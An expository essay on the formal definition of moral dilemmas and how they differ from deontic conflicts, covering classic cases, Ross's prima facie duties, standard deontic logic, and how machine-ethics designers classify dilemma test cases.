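# Formal definitions of moral dilemmas and how they differ from deontic conflicts

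## Obligations, conflicts and the classic cases

A moral dilemma is, roughly, a situation in which a person morally ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such situations ever occur. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, logicians study a related notion, the deontic conflict. This is a set of obligations that nobody could fulfil together, whether they come from morality, the law, a contract or an office manual. The two literatures share many of their examples and most of their symbols, so it is easy to confuse three questions: whether a situation calls for moral reasoning, whether the obligations in it conflict, and whether it is a moral dilemma.

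Every moral dilemma contains a conflict and calls for moral reasoning, but neither feature is enough to make a dilemma. Someone who finds a wallet in the street faces a moral question but no conflict, because she ought to try to return it and nothing of any weight counts against doing so. A clerk whose manual requires him to keep all forms in the blue folder, and also to keep the blue folder empty on Fridays, has conflicting obligations but hardly a moral question. If a father has promised to meet a friend for lunch and his child starts to choke, he has a moral conflict, but nobody doubts what he ought to do.

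### Three cases

The oldest of the classic cases comes from Plato's *Republic*. A man accepts weapons from a friend who is in his right mind, and the friend later goes mad and demands them back. Socrates says that the man ought not to return them, and Cephalus, who had explained justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts, agrees.

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a pupil whose elder brother had been killed in the German offensive of 1940. The pupil wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces in England, but his mother lived alone with him and he was her only consolation. Staying was sure to help her, but if he left to fight for a whole nation, he might end up in a Spanish camp or at a desk filling in forms.

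The last case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, and McConnell retells it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she does not choose, both will die.

The cases differ in where the conflict comes from and in how easily it can be resolved. Plato's borrower faces a conflict between two moral precepts, repaying debts and protecting people from harm, and the second is clearly stronger in his situation. McConnell adds that the borrower can return the weapons once the owner is no longer a threat. Many people therefore find the case too easy to count as a genuine dilemma.

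Sartre's student also faces two precepts with no agreed way to rank them. Sartre thought no doctrine could rank them for him. Under Christian teaching, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but he must still work out which neighbour and which road. McConnell reports two readings of the case. On one, the only difficulty is that the student is uncertain about the consequences. If he knew he would make a difference to the war, he ought to go; if he knew he would make almost none, he ought to stay. On the other, the two obligations are equally weighty, and more information about the war would not settle the matter.

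Sophie's case is harder still, because the same precept obliges her to save her son and to save her daughter. A fixed ranking of moral rules cannot resolve her conflict, which involves only one rule. Such a ranking also works poorly for conflicts between different rules, since preventing a slight harm does not always matter more than keeping a very important promise.

The name "Plato's Dilemma" can be misleading. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), McNamara and Van De Putte use it for the case of the lunch appointment and the choking child, which they take from the philosopher E. J. Lemmon. That case does not include Plato's example of the borrowed weapons.

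### What the borrower still owes

A few lines later, Plato has Socrates touch on whether the obligation to return the weapons has vanished or survives in some form. Socrates says that what the friend deposited is still due to him "in a sense", although nobody ought to hand it over while the friend is out of his mind.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use for this. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, a chapter of his 1930 book *The Right and the Good*, Ross defines a "prima facie duty" as a characteristic that an act has because it is an act of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise. An act with this characteristic would be a duty proper if it were not also an act of some other morally significant kind. The borrower would have a duty to hand over the weapons if that were only the return of a borrowed thing, but it would also arm a madman.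 So he has a prima facie obligation to return the weapons and a weightier one to keep people safe. His all-things-considered obligation, the one that remains when he has weighed everything relevant, is to hold on to them.

Ross offers no formula for weighing prima facie duties against each other. A person who has more than one has to study the situation as fully as she can until she forms the considered opinion ("it is never more") that one duty is more incumbent on her than any other. Ross suspects that people are always in such situations. If he is right, conflicts between prima facie duties happen every day, and most go unnoticed.

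The term *prima facie* is slightly misleading because it suggests an obligation that only appears to hold at first glance. Ross meant a real obligation that can be outweighed, which is why many philosophers now prefer *pro tanto* ("to that extent"). An outweighed obligation can still require something of a person afterward. In Ross's own example, as McConnell reports it, a person breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help someone in need. She does nothing wrong, but she should still make it up to the person she let down. Similarly, the borrower should give the weapons back when his friend recovers.

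Everyone agrees that prima facie obligations conflict, but this does not settle whether there are moral dilemmas. The full definition of a moral dilemma also requires that neither obligation override the other, and philosophers dispute whether such cases exist. Ross assumed, as Kant and Mill had before him, that an adequate moral theory does not allow them. Philosophers began to seriously challenge that assumption only in the last sixty years or so.

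### The notation

Deontic logic replaces phrases such as "he ought to" with operators that attach to whole sentences. The letter A below stands for any sentence, such as "the borrower returns the weapons".

| Symbol | Reading | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| ¬A | not A | basic |
| A ∧ B | A and B | basic |
| A → B | if A, then B | basic |
| OA | it is obligatory that A | basic |
| PA | it is permitted that A | ¬O¬A |
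| FA | it is forbidden that A | O¬A |
| □A | it is necessary that A | basic |
| ◇A | it is possible that A | ¬□¬A |

An act is thus permitted if there is no obligation not to do it, and forbidden if there is such an obligation. Suppose Ann has borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon, but may choose whether to charge the battery fully. If r stands for "Ann returns the car by noon" and c for "Ann charges it fully", then Or is true, and so is F¬r, because failing to return the car by noon is forbidden. Pc and P¬c are also true. Logicians call an act optional when both doing it and not doing it are permitted.

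The box and the diamond can express several senses of necessity and possibility. Logicians usually read □A as logical necessity, meaning that A could not be false without contradiction. A weaker sense is more useful for moral conflicts, since it is logically possible for Sophie to save both children but the guard prevents it. McConnell therefore reads the box as physical necessity when he writes these arguments out, so that "cannot" covers what the world prevents as well as what logic excludes.

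### Standard deontic logic

Logicians usually give O an exact meaning using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A world v is acceptable from a world w when everything obligatory at w happens in v. OA is then true at w when A holds in all the worlds acceptable from w, PA when A holds in at least one, and FA when A holds in none. The theory also assumes that, for every w, at least one world is acceptable.

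Many writers call these worlds "ideal", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* warns that the word can mislead. A world in which Ann returns the car on time and then buys her friend dinner is presumably better than one in which she only returns the car. If "ideal" meant "best in every respect", she would buy dinner in every ideal world, and buying dinner would be obligatory, though it plainly goes beyond her duty. "Ideal" must therefore mean only that people meet all their obligations.

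Standard deontic logic, or SDL, is the system that matches this picture. It has four ingredients.

- All of ordinary propositional logic, including the rule that from A and A → B one may infer B. If Jones is at home, and the lights are on if he is at home, then the lights are on.
- Axiom K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). It ought to be that, if Jones goes to help his neighbours, he tells them he is coming. He ought to go. So he ought to tell them.
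- Axiom D: OA → ¬O¬A. If Ann ought to return the car by noon, then it is not the case that she ought not to return it by noon.
- The rule of necessitation: if A is a theorem, so is OA. "It is raining or it is not raining" is a theorem, so it is obligatory that it is raining or not raining.

The last example sounds absurd, and few logicians defend the rule on its merits. McNamara and Van De Putte describe it as a convenience that keeps SDL inside a well-studied family of logics. They also give the natural objection that before any rational agent existed, there were presumably no obligations, not even trivial ones. SDL deliberately omits the axiom OA → A. Unlike what is necessary, what is obligatory may not happen, because the actual world need not be among the acceptable ones.

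Axiom D matters most here because it rules out direct conflicts. It follows from the assumption that there is at least one acceptable world. If A and ¬A were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that world, which is impossible. Yet people do face such conflicts. A man under pressure promises Jones that he will meet him and promises Smith that he won't meet Jones. In SDL, his two obligations, Oj and O¬j, are inconsistent.

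A logician can respond by changing the system, or by keeping it and restricting O to all-things-considered obligations. On the second approach, the two promises are prima facie obligations, and SDL applies only to the result of weighing them. The restriction works for Plato's borrower, who has a single all-things-considered obligation. It works for Sophie only if the weighing leaves her with a single obligation too, which defenders of moral dilemmas deny.

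The same axiom is part of a traditional classification that looks like common sense, in which every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. McNamara and Van De Putte show in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, given the definitions in the table, this classification is equivalent to the claim that obligations cannot conflict. The definition of "optional" already excludes acts that are obligatory or forbidden, but axiom D is needed to ensure that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. A programmer who gives each act exactly one of the three labels has therefore excluded conflicts of obligation, perhaps without meaning to.

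### Agglomeration, inheritance and "ought implies can"

Three further principles come up constantly in arguments about dilemmas. The father with the choking child can illustrate them all.

Agglomeration, which logicians often call aggregation, allows separate obligations to combine: (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B). If the father ought to take his child to hospital and ought to tell his friend that he will miss lunch, then he ought to do both.

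Under the inheritance principle, if A ought to be the case and A necessitates B, then B ought to be the case: □(A → B) → (OA → OB). If he ought to take the child to hospital, and cannot do so without leaving the house, then he ought to leave the house.

"Ought implies can" limits obligations to what is possible: OA → ◇A. If no vehicle could reach the hospital in under half an hour, no one has an obligation to get a child there in ten minutes.

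Agglomeration is a theorem of SDL because if A and B each hold in all acceptable worlds, then so does A ∧ B. Inheritance is also part of SDL when the necessity is logical. Stating "ought implies can" requires the diamond, which SDL lacks, so logicians have to extend the system. The logician Stig Kanger did so by defining "A is obligatory" as "A is necessary if all normative demands are to be met" and assuming that it is possible to meet them all. It follows that anything obligatory is possible.

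Agglomeration and "ought implies can" each seem harmless in the father example. But Nair (2015) points out in *Moral dilemmas* that the two principles yield a contradiction when combined with a moral dilemma. Anyone who accepts both must therefore deny that moral dilemmas exist.

### Why the classification matters

What a person should do next depends on which kind of situation she is in. If one obligation overrides the other, she should act on the stronger and make what amends she can for the weaker. If she merely lacks information, as Sartre's student may, she should look for more. In a genuine dilemma, no further information would help, and she will fail in some requirement whatever she does. This can happen even when the rules themselves are consistent. In McConnell's example, a defence attorney must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court when the client commits perjury.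 The attorney could fulfil both duties if clients never lied under oath, but the duties conflict when a client confides that he has done so.

The designer of an artificial agent has to settle these responses in advance. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that an agent's moral competence includes handling situations in which no option is permissible, whether by taking the least objectionable option, asking someone else or postponing the action. A designer who misclassifies the test cases can easily believe that an agent has this competence when it does not. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that received feedback from a "moral judge" over 100 episodes, in a simulation where its duty to rescue people could clash with its duty to prevent anyone from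 going over the edge of a bridge. The agent learned which duty takes priority and acted accordingly. This conflict has a correct ranking, as the borrower's does, so although the simulation is called a "moral dilemma", success at it gives no evidence about how the agent would behave in Sophie's position.

The opposite mistake is to conclude too soon that a case is a dilemma. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) deals with situations in which every obvious option violates some moral requirement, but an option the agent has not yet noticed may violate none. For example, the cab of a runaway train may contain buttons and levers whose effects the agent does not know. An agent that immediately classifies the case as a dilemma has no reason to try them.

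## Choosing a definition of a moral dilemma

A designer who wants to avoid both mistakes needs a definition that she can check against a new case, one condition at a time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McConnell gives the standard one. The agent ought to do each of two or more actions, can do each of them, and cannot do them all. He then adds a condition from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, that neither requirement overrides the other. For two actions A and B, the definition reads:

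OA, OB, ◇A, ◇B, ¬◇(A ∧ B), and neither requirement overrides the other.

The last condition stays in words because the notation has no symbol for the weight of an obligation.

### What each condition keeps out

Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* describes an example. Forgetful David has promised to call his wife at exactly 5 p.m. and to call a friend at the same time. Suppose that the promises matter equally and that a three-way call would satisfy nobody. David ought to make each call and can make either one, but he cannot make both, and neither promise outweighs the other. The case meets all six conditions. Without any one of them, the definition would also cover cases that hardly anyone would call dilemmas.

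OA and OB put a moral requirement on each side. If only one side needed a moral requirement, a clash between morality and self-interest would count as a dilemma. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in his encyclopedia article *Moral Dilemmas*, gives the example of a woman who would gain by lying to a potential employer, which is a temptation rather than a dilemma. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin 2023) uses the term more broadly, and includes among its "ethical dilemmas" a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley and has to resist the urge to hurry on to an important meeting. The standard definition excludes her case because her career gives her a reason to keep walking but no moral requirement to do so.

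Even a moral reason may not be a requirement. In Sinnott-Armstrong's usage, a moral reason is a requirement if failing to act on it would be wrong without an adequate justification or excuse. A woman who can help only one of two equally needy people has a moral reason to help each, but if she helps enough people at other times, she may not be required to help either. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) excludes such cases on similar grounds, provided that neither person has a particular claim on her help. Sinnott-Armstrong also reports that defenders of dilemmas show that a requirement is real by taking away the competing reason and asking whether it would then be wrong not to act. For example, if David had promised nothing to his wife, it would plainly be wrong not to call his friend.

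The conditions ◇A and ◇B exclude cases in which the agent is simply unable to do one or both of the required actions. If a lifeguard ought to save each of two swimmers but can reach only one, he has no choice to make about whom to save. Without ◇A, this would still count as a dilemma when A is saving the unreachable swimmer. ◇B excludes the corresponding case in which the other swimmer is out of reach. Without either condition, a bankrupt who owes two debts and can pay neither would also be in a dilemma. Both conditions are redundant if "ought implies can", because OA then guarantees ◇A and OB guarantees ◇B. They matter to philosophers such as Lemmon, who took dilemmas as a counterexample to that principle.

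Without the condition ¬◇(A ∧ B), the definition would count two obligations as a dilemma even when the agent can fulfil both. For example, David would face a dilemma if he had promised one call for five o'clock and the other for six, although he could make both. Whether the condition holds depends on how one describes the actions. "Return the weapons at some time" is compatible with "keep the weapons from a madman today", but "return the weapons today" is not. Test cases should therefore include the deadline in the description of the action.

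The condition about overriding excludes the lunch appointment and the choking child. It is easy to confuse with the conditions OA and OB, because a requirement can be either cancelled or overridden. If David's friend rings at four to say that he need not bother, the promise is cancelled. It no longer binds David, so there is no conflict. If David's wife has had an accident and is waiting for his call, the promise to the friend still binds him but is overridden. Some opponents of dilemmas hold that an overridden requirement is no longer a requirement. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that they confuse overriding with cancellation. He compares requirements with physical forces, which can still have some effect when they meet a stronger force.

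### How strong the requirements must be

How many situations count as moral dilemmas depends on the strength of the obligations that O stands for. If O stands for prima facie obligations and the condition about overriding is dropped, even the father at lunch is in a dilemma, and the definition no longer singles out the cases in which weighing the obligations fails to produce an answer.

At the other extreme, O stands for all-things-considered obligations. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, defends this reading, which fits what people usually mean by a tragic choice, where the agent has weighed everything and still ought to do both. But Brink also gives a reason to think that no situation satisfies the definition on this reading. He accepts that some conflicts between prima facie obligations are insoluble, but argues that the agent's only all-things-considered obligation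 in such a conflict is to satisfy one or the other. On this view, David's obligation is O(A ∨ B) rather than OA ∧ OB, and if he calls his wife, he has done everything he ought to do.

Sinnott-Armstrong's definition lies between these two. It requires two prima facie obligations, neither of which overrides the other, but it does not require that both survive as separate final verdicts. De Haan (2001) argues in *The Definition of Moral Dilemmas* that defenders of dilemmas need something in between, because "reason" is too weak a word to define dilemmas with and "ought" is too strong. In the logical arguments against dilemmas, "A ought to be done" means that A is permissible and its rival is not. If the rival also ought to be done, each action is both permissible and impermissible.

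The middle reading has a practical advantage for classifying cases. Brink and Sinnott-Armstrong could agree that David has two requirements and that neither outweighs the other, but they would disagree about whether he does wrong when he leaves one unmet. Someone using the middle reading can label the case without first settling that dispute.

Some philosophers define a dilemma as a situation in which every alternative is wrong, but using the word "wrong" reopens the dispute. Sinnott-Armstrong notes that this definition is equivalent to his own if an act is wrong whenever it violates a requirement that nothing overrides. If an act is wrong only when it violates an overriding requirement, dilemmas are obviously impossible, because each requirement would have to override the other. Sayre-McCord ties "wrong" to blame, so that an agent is in a genuine dilemma only if every option would be an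 appropriate ground for condemnation or guilt. For him, owing an apology afterwards is not enough, because a person may owe one for disappointing a legitimate expectation even though she did the right thing.

Neither requirement overrides the other when they are equal or when they are incomparable, meaning that neither is stronger and they are not equal. A conflict between two different kinds of value does not by itself show that the requirements are incomparable. Suppose that a person can avoid hurting a friend only by breaking a promise to him. If the value of keeping promises and the value of not causing pain were incomparable as such, this case would seem to be a dilemma. But so would Suikkanen's case, in which a demon will inflict twenty years of excruciating pain on a friend if the agent keeps a promise to meet her at a café, and that is plainly not a dilemma. Classifying a case therefore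 requires checking whether the particular promise and the particular amount of pain are incomparable.

Some philosophers would drop the condition about overriding. McConnell reports the view of the political theorist Michael Walzer, who considers a politician who authorises torture to uncover a bomb plot. Walzer thinks that the politician should put the good of the community first, but that he is still in a genuine dilemma because he cannot avoid doing evil. In *The Role of Dilemmas in Law*, Azevedo (2024) contrasts definitions based on inevitable loss or wrongdoing, like this one, with definitions based on the impossibility of a rational decision. On the second approach, which she finds in Martínez Zorrilla and Alvarez, a dilemma occurs when a moral system has no criterion, scale or procedure for picking out the obligation that finally holds. The politician is in a dilemma only on the first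 approach, since Walzer tells him what to do. David is in a dilemma on the second approach even if nobody would blame him for the missed call.

### Two obligations, or no permissible option?

One can describe David's trouble by saying that he ought to call his wife and ought to call his friend, or that whatever he does at five o'clock, including calling nobody, is wrong. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, calls a situation an obligation dilemma if more than one action is obligatory, and a prohibition dilemma if no feasible action is permissible. He argues that the two are distinct, and that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against the possibility of prohibition dilemmas.

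Whether one kind reduces to the other depends on what "obligatory" means. In *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality* (1992), Vallentyne distinguishes two senses. An action is weakly obligatory if no alternative to it is permissible, and strongly obligatory if it is also permissible itself.

Obligation dilemmas are impossible in the strong sense of obligation. If David had a strong obligation to call his wife, calling his friend would be impermissible. But if he also had a strong obligation to call his friend, calling his friend would be permissible, which is a contradiction. This argument does not rule out prohibition dilemmas.

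In the weak sense, the two kinds coincide whenever the agent has more than one option. If everything David can do is wrong, then all the alternatives to each option are wrong, so each option is weakly obligatory. Conversely, if calling his wife is weakly obligatory, every other option is impermissible. If calling his friend is also weakly obligatory, then calling his wife is impermissible too, so David has no permissible option.

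The equivalence has odd consequences. Suppose a driver's brakes have failed and she will hit one of two pedestrians whatever she does. If hitting either is wrong, she has a weak obligation to hit the one on the left, because the alternative is to hit the one on the right. Vallentyne would reserve "obligatory" for the strong sense and call such actions "quasi-obligatory", since calling them obligatory doesn't help her decide what to do.

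The cases of the driver and David show that a situation can fit one of the two descriptions without fitting the other. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that one can define an impermissible act as one that violates an overriding requirement. On that usage David may call either person, even though he is in a dilemma by the standard definition, so a program that searches for situations with no permissible option will miss his case. A program that searches for two actions the agent ought to perform will miss the driver's case, because the driver has no duty to hit anyone.

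The remedy in her case is to let A and B stand for omissions. She ought not to hit the left pedestrian, ought not to hit the right one, and cannot avoid both. With three options, checking obligations in pairs is not enough. Suppose Sophie ought not to give up her son, ought not to give up her daughter, and ought not to refuse the choice. She can comply with any two of these prohibitions by violating the third, but not with all three. The standard definition includes the words "two or more" to cover such cases.

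Benabbou, Lourdeaux and Lenne (2018) formalize the distinction in *Un modèle de génération de dilemmes de prohibition et d'obligation*, a paper on training simulators. They wanted software that could create dilemmas for a learner driver during a simulation, so that nobody had to script them beforehand. Their formulas use no deontic operators. In them, a₁ and a₂ are actions and NC stands for negative consequences, which may differ from clause to clause.

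- Obligation dilemma: ¬a₁ leads to NC; ¬a₂ leads to NC; and (a₁ ∨ a₂) ∧ ¬(a₁ ∧ a₂).
- Prohibition dilemma: a₁ leads to NC; a₂ leads to NC; and ¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₂ leads to NC.

In an obligation dilemma, the agent must be unable to do both things, or he could do both without loss. In a prohibition dilemma, doing nothing must also turn out badly, or he could escape the dilemma that way. Sophie's case meets this second condition because the guard threatens to kill both children if she does nothing.

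If "leads to" is read as "is always followed by", these formulas are nearly equivalent, much as Vallentyne's weak obligations are. In an obligation dilemma, doing a₁ means omitting a₂, which has negative consequences, and doing a₂ means omitting a₁, which also has negative consequences. So every obligation dilemma meets the formula for a prohibition dilemma. The converse fails only because a prohibition dilemma need not exclude doing both a₁ and a₂. The larger difference from Vallentyne is in NC. Benabbou and colleagues count damage to property and lost points on a driving licence as negative consequences, as well as injuries and violations of moral values, so a motorist who must choose between two fines satisfies their formula without facing any moral question.

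Tassella and colleagues adapt the "no permissible option" definition for software that warns its user about dilemmas. The software learns a score for how well each action serves each of several moral values, and compares it with the best score the action could have had. The user sets a threshold for each value, as a percentage of that best score. An action is acceptable if it reaches every threshold, and a situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable. For example, if the thresholds are 80 and 75 per cent, an action that achieves 85 per cent on the first value and 80 per cent on the second is acceptable.

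The same situation can be a dilemma for one user and not for another. The researchers intend this because they want the user to have a say in what counts as a dilemma. Someone who sets every threshold to zero will never face a dilemma, while a demanding user will face many, including some in which one option is clearly the best, because the definition has no condition about overriding.

### Which divisions belong in the definition

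Philosophers draw several other distinctions between dilemmas. Some determine which cases count as dilemmas, and others only classify the cases that do.

The definition of a moral dilemma includes the distinction between epistemic conflicts, where one requirement takes priority but the agent does not know which, and ontological conflicts, where neither requirement takes priority. McConnell says that genuine dilemmas, if there are any, are ontological. The condition that neither requirement overrides the other limits dilemmas to ontological conflicts because it concerns the requirements, not what the agent knows about them. A system that reports a dilemma whenever its confidence is low is therefore using a different definition.

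The distinction between symmetrical and asymmetrical dilemmas only classifies dilemmas and doesn't determine what counts as one. In a symmetrical case such as Sophie's, both requirements come from the same precept. This makes it easier to show that neither overrides the other, but an asymmetrical case with two incomparable requirements would be just as much a dilemma. Tassella and colleagues use "ontological" and "symmetrical" for the same class, but as McConnell uses the terms, the ontological class is wider than the symmetrical one.

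Writers disagree about whether it matters how the agent got into the situation. David caused his own conflict by forgetting one promise when he made the other, whereas the guard forced Sophie into hers. Most writers use this difference to classify cases, but *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* defines dilemmas as situations that arise "through no fault of a person's own", which may exclude David's. The philosopher Alan Donagan accepts that wrongdoers can put themselves in dilemmas, but he doesn't consider this a flaw in moral theory, since a person who has broken the rules can expect trouble. Thomas Hill replies that morality should tell people how to act rightly from now on, whatever they did before. Hill's point is especially relevant to anyone designing an agent, because an agent that has made two incompatible commitments must still decide what to do when they come due.

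The definition also requires that the conflicting obligations belong to a single agent. If two parents each ought to get their own child into the last place in a lifeboat, they cannot both succeed, but neither parent has two incompatible obligations. McConnell calls this an interpersonal conflict. Alexander Dietz describes a borderline case in which a small group ought to save two strangers while one of its members ought to save her own child. The group can succeed only if everyone helps, so its obligation conflicts with hers.

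### Does anything meet the strict definition?

Sophie and David satisfy the standard definition if neither requirement overrides the other. It is harder to say whether people are ever in situations where they do wrong whatever they choose. The best-known argument that they sometimes are, put forward by Bernard Williams in 1965 and Ruth Barcan Marcus in 1980, starts from how people feel afterwards. Sartre's student will feel guilty about his mother if he joins the Free French and about the war if he stays. Guilt would be appropriate in both cases, and it is appropriate only when a person has done wrong, so he will do wrong either way. Philosophers call what is left over after such a choice the moral remainder or residue.

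The argument has some intuitive support. In Greek legend, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to appease the goddess Artemis and save his troops. Sayre-McCord observes that the more easily Agamemnon makes this choice, the more vicious he seems.

Earl Conee and McConnell object that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad, but he might feel regret rather than guilt, and regret does not involve the belief that one has done wrong. In an example McConnell borrows from Edmund Santurri, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, though she has done nothing wrong. Since regret can be as strong as guilt, nobody can tell the two apart by how bad the student feels, and one would first have to know whether he did wrong.

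Other critics deny that guilt and amends are always evidence of wrongdoing. In McConnell's example, a boy on a sled skids under a car and dies. The driver, Bill, was careful, had the right of way and could not have seen him. Bill feels something very like guilt, and people would find it strange if he calmly said that he had nothing to apologise for. Simon Blackburn makes a similar point about amends. A coach who rightly picks one girl for the team over another will probably encourage the girl who missed out and give her some tips, though the choice involved no moral conflict. Adam Smith had already written that Oedipus and Jocasta, who commit terrible offences out of ignorance, have something to atone for although neither is guilty.

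Bill's case is weaker evidence than it looks, because McConnell grants that at one level the guilt is unwarranted. A defender of dilemmas can say that Sophie's guilt is appropriate while Bill's is only natural. Defenders can also answer the charge of circularity by offering the argument as an explanation instead of a proof. Sinnott-Armstrong describes this version, in which a real requirement on each side best explains why remorse, an apology or compensation is in order after either choice.

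Even if that explanation is right, it supports only part of the definition. Ross's promise-breaker also owes amends, although one of her requirements clearly overrides the other. Remainders can show that an unmet requirement kept its force, but not that nothing outweighed it. To show that, defenders of dilemmas usually appeal to symmetry. Both of Sophie's obligations come from one precept, and it makes no sense to say that a precept overrides itself.

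Opponents answer the argument from symmetry by saying that Sophie has a disjunctive obligation to save one child or the other, which she meets if she saves one. McConnell points out that this sounds natural in other cases. If a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning people, few would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. The reply is less convincing for prohibition dilemmas, because whichever act the agent chooses is still forbidden. McConnell counts Sophie's case as a prohibition dilemma and the student's, if it is genuine, as an obligation dilemma, so the disjunctive reply may work less well for Sophie than for the student.

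Lisa Tessman defends dilemmas more strongly. She holds that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that violating them causes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit makes up for. If two such requirements conflict, moral failure is inevitable. Donagan's theory offers a way to avoid this conclusion. He thinks moral rules hold absolutely, but each contains tacit conditions that account for the apparent exceptions, so two absolute rules need not conflict. This works well for promises, which people commonly understand to lapse in an emergency, but it is much less clear what tacit condition would release Sophie from protecting one of her children.

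Conee has also argued directly that dilemmas are impossible. In Vallentyne's reconstruction, an obligatory action is one that the agent performs in all the morally best lives still open to her. Two incompatible actions cannot both occur in one life, so they cannot both be obligatory. Vallentyne replies that the argument depends on a comparative conception of morality, on which the best available option is always good enough. A person who believes that breaking a promise is never good enough will reject this conception. She can agree that David should call his wife if that is the best he can do, and still say that calling her falls short of what morality requires.

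Vallentyne concludes that no morally neutral argument can settle the matter, because it depends on what the correct moral norms are. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* makes the related argument that the debate could depend on whether morality can absolutely prohibit allowing something to happen, which is a question for normative ethics, not logic. A designer is in no position to settle this, but she can have an agent record separately whether neither requirement overrides the other and whether, on a given moral theory, no option is permissible. The three classic cases show how often these two records would differ from each other and from the looser definitions.

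| A dilemma is a situation with ... | Plato's borrower | Sartre's student | Sophie |
|---|---|---|---|
| conflicting prima facie obligations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| conflicting requirements, neither of which overrides the other | No: preventing harm overrides repaying the debt | Yes if the duties are equal or incomparable; no if he only lacks information | Yes |
| conflicting all-things-considered obligations | No | No if he ought only to do one or the other | No if she ought only to save one or the other |
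| no permissible option | No: he may keep the weapons | Only if leaving and staying are both wrong | Only if giving up either child is wrong, and refusing is too |
| grounds for blame or guilt whatever the agent does | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| no rational way to decide | No | Yes, unless more information would decide it | Yes |
| negative consequences whatever the agent does | Yes: a broken agreement or an armed madman | Yes | Yes |
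| no option that reaches the user's thresholds | Yes if the user sets a high threshold for repaying debts on time | Depends on the thresholds | Yes, unless the user sets a very low threshold for protecting each child |

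## Writing a dilemma in deontic logic

To write a moral dilemma in deontic logic, logicians usually work with just three conditions of the standard definition:

OA, OB, ¬◇(A ∧ B).

Vaz and Maruchi (2025), in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, define a moral dilemma by these three alone, without the condition about overriding.

The three formulas do not contradict each other. Even OA and O¬A do not, because the contradictory of OA is ¬OA, as McConnell points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A contradiction appears only when one adds other principles about obligation, and either of two pairs of principles is enough to produce it.

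### Two contradictions

Let A be "David calls his wife at five" and B be "David calls his friend at five". The inheritance argument combines the inheritance principle with axiom D of standard deontic logic, OA → ¬O¬A. In the literature on dilemmas, this axiom is called the principle of deontic consistency.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | the promise to his wife |
| 2 | OB | the promise to his friend |
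| 3 | ¬◇(A ∧ B) | he cannot make both calls |
| 4 | □(B → ¬A) | from 3 |
| 5 | □(B → ¬A) → (OB → O¬A) | inheritance |
| 6 | O¬A | from 2, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬O¬A | from 1, by deontic consistency |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. If David calls his friend, he can't call his wife, so if he ought to call his friend, he ought not to call his wife. But he also ought to call her, and deontic consistency rules out the same act being both obligatory and forbidden.

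The agglomeration argument starts from the same three premises and adds agglomeration and "ought implies can".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | the promise to his wife |
| 2 | OB | the promise to his friend |
| 3 | ¬◇(A ∧ B) | he cannot make both calls |
| 4 | (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B) | agglomeration |
| 5 | O(A ∧ B) | from 1, 2 and 4 |
| 6 | O(A ∧ B) → ◇(A ∧ B) | "ought implies can" |
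| 7 | ◇(A ∧ B) | from 5 and 6 |

Here lines 3 and 7 contradict each other.

Anyone who believes in dilemmas has to give up at least one principle from each pair. Rejecting agglomeration, for example, does not block the inheritance argument. Still, most of the debate has been about the agglomeration argument, perhaps because of Bernard Williams's influential 1965 paper. McConnell finds this odd, since the inheritance argument rests on firmer principles. One of them, deontic consistency, follows from two claims that seem true by definition: whatever is obligatory is permitted, and an act is permitted if and only if it is not forbidden. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a deontic logic without this principle would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Brink also bases his case against dilemmas on paradoxes that he considers more secure than the agglomeration paradox.

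Inheritance is easier to doubt. Suppose it ought to be the case that you help a man who has been robbed. Helping a man who has been robbed entails that he has been robbed, so by inheritance it ought to be the case that he has been robbed. In a puzzle from Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross), inheritance implies that a person who ought to send a letter ought to send it or burn it. Such puzzles give defenders of dilemmas an independent reason to reject inheritance. McConnell argues that if their only reason for rejecting a principle is that it rules out dilemmas, the two sides are in a standoff.

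Opponents such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman regard the principles as conceptual truths and therefore deny that dilemmas are possible. Among the defenders, Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can", while Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up agglomeration. John Holbo thinks the principles hold only in ideal worlds. In the real world, on his view, they are rules of thumb that encourage a person in a conflict to look for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

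### Marcus on consistency

A related charge against moral theories that allow dilemmas is that their rules must be inconsistent. Ruth Barcan Marcus answers it by defining a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there.

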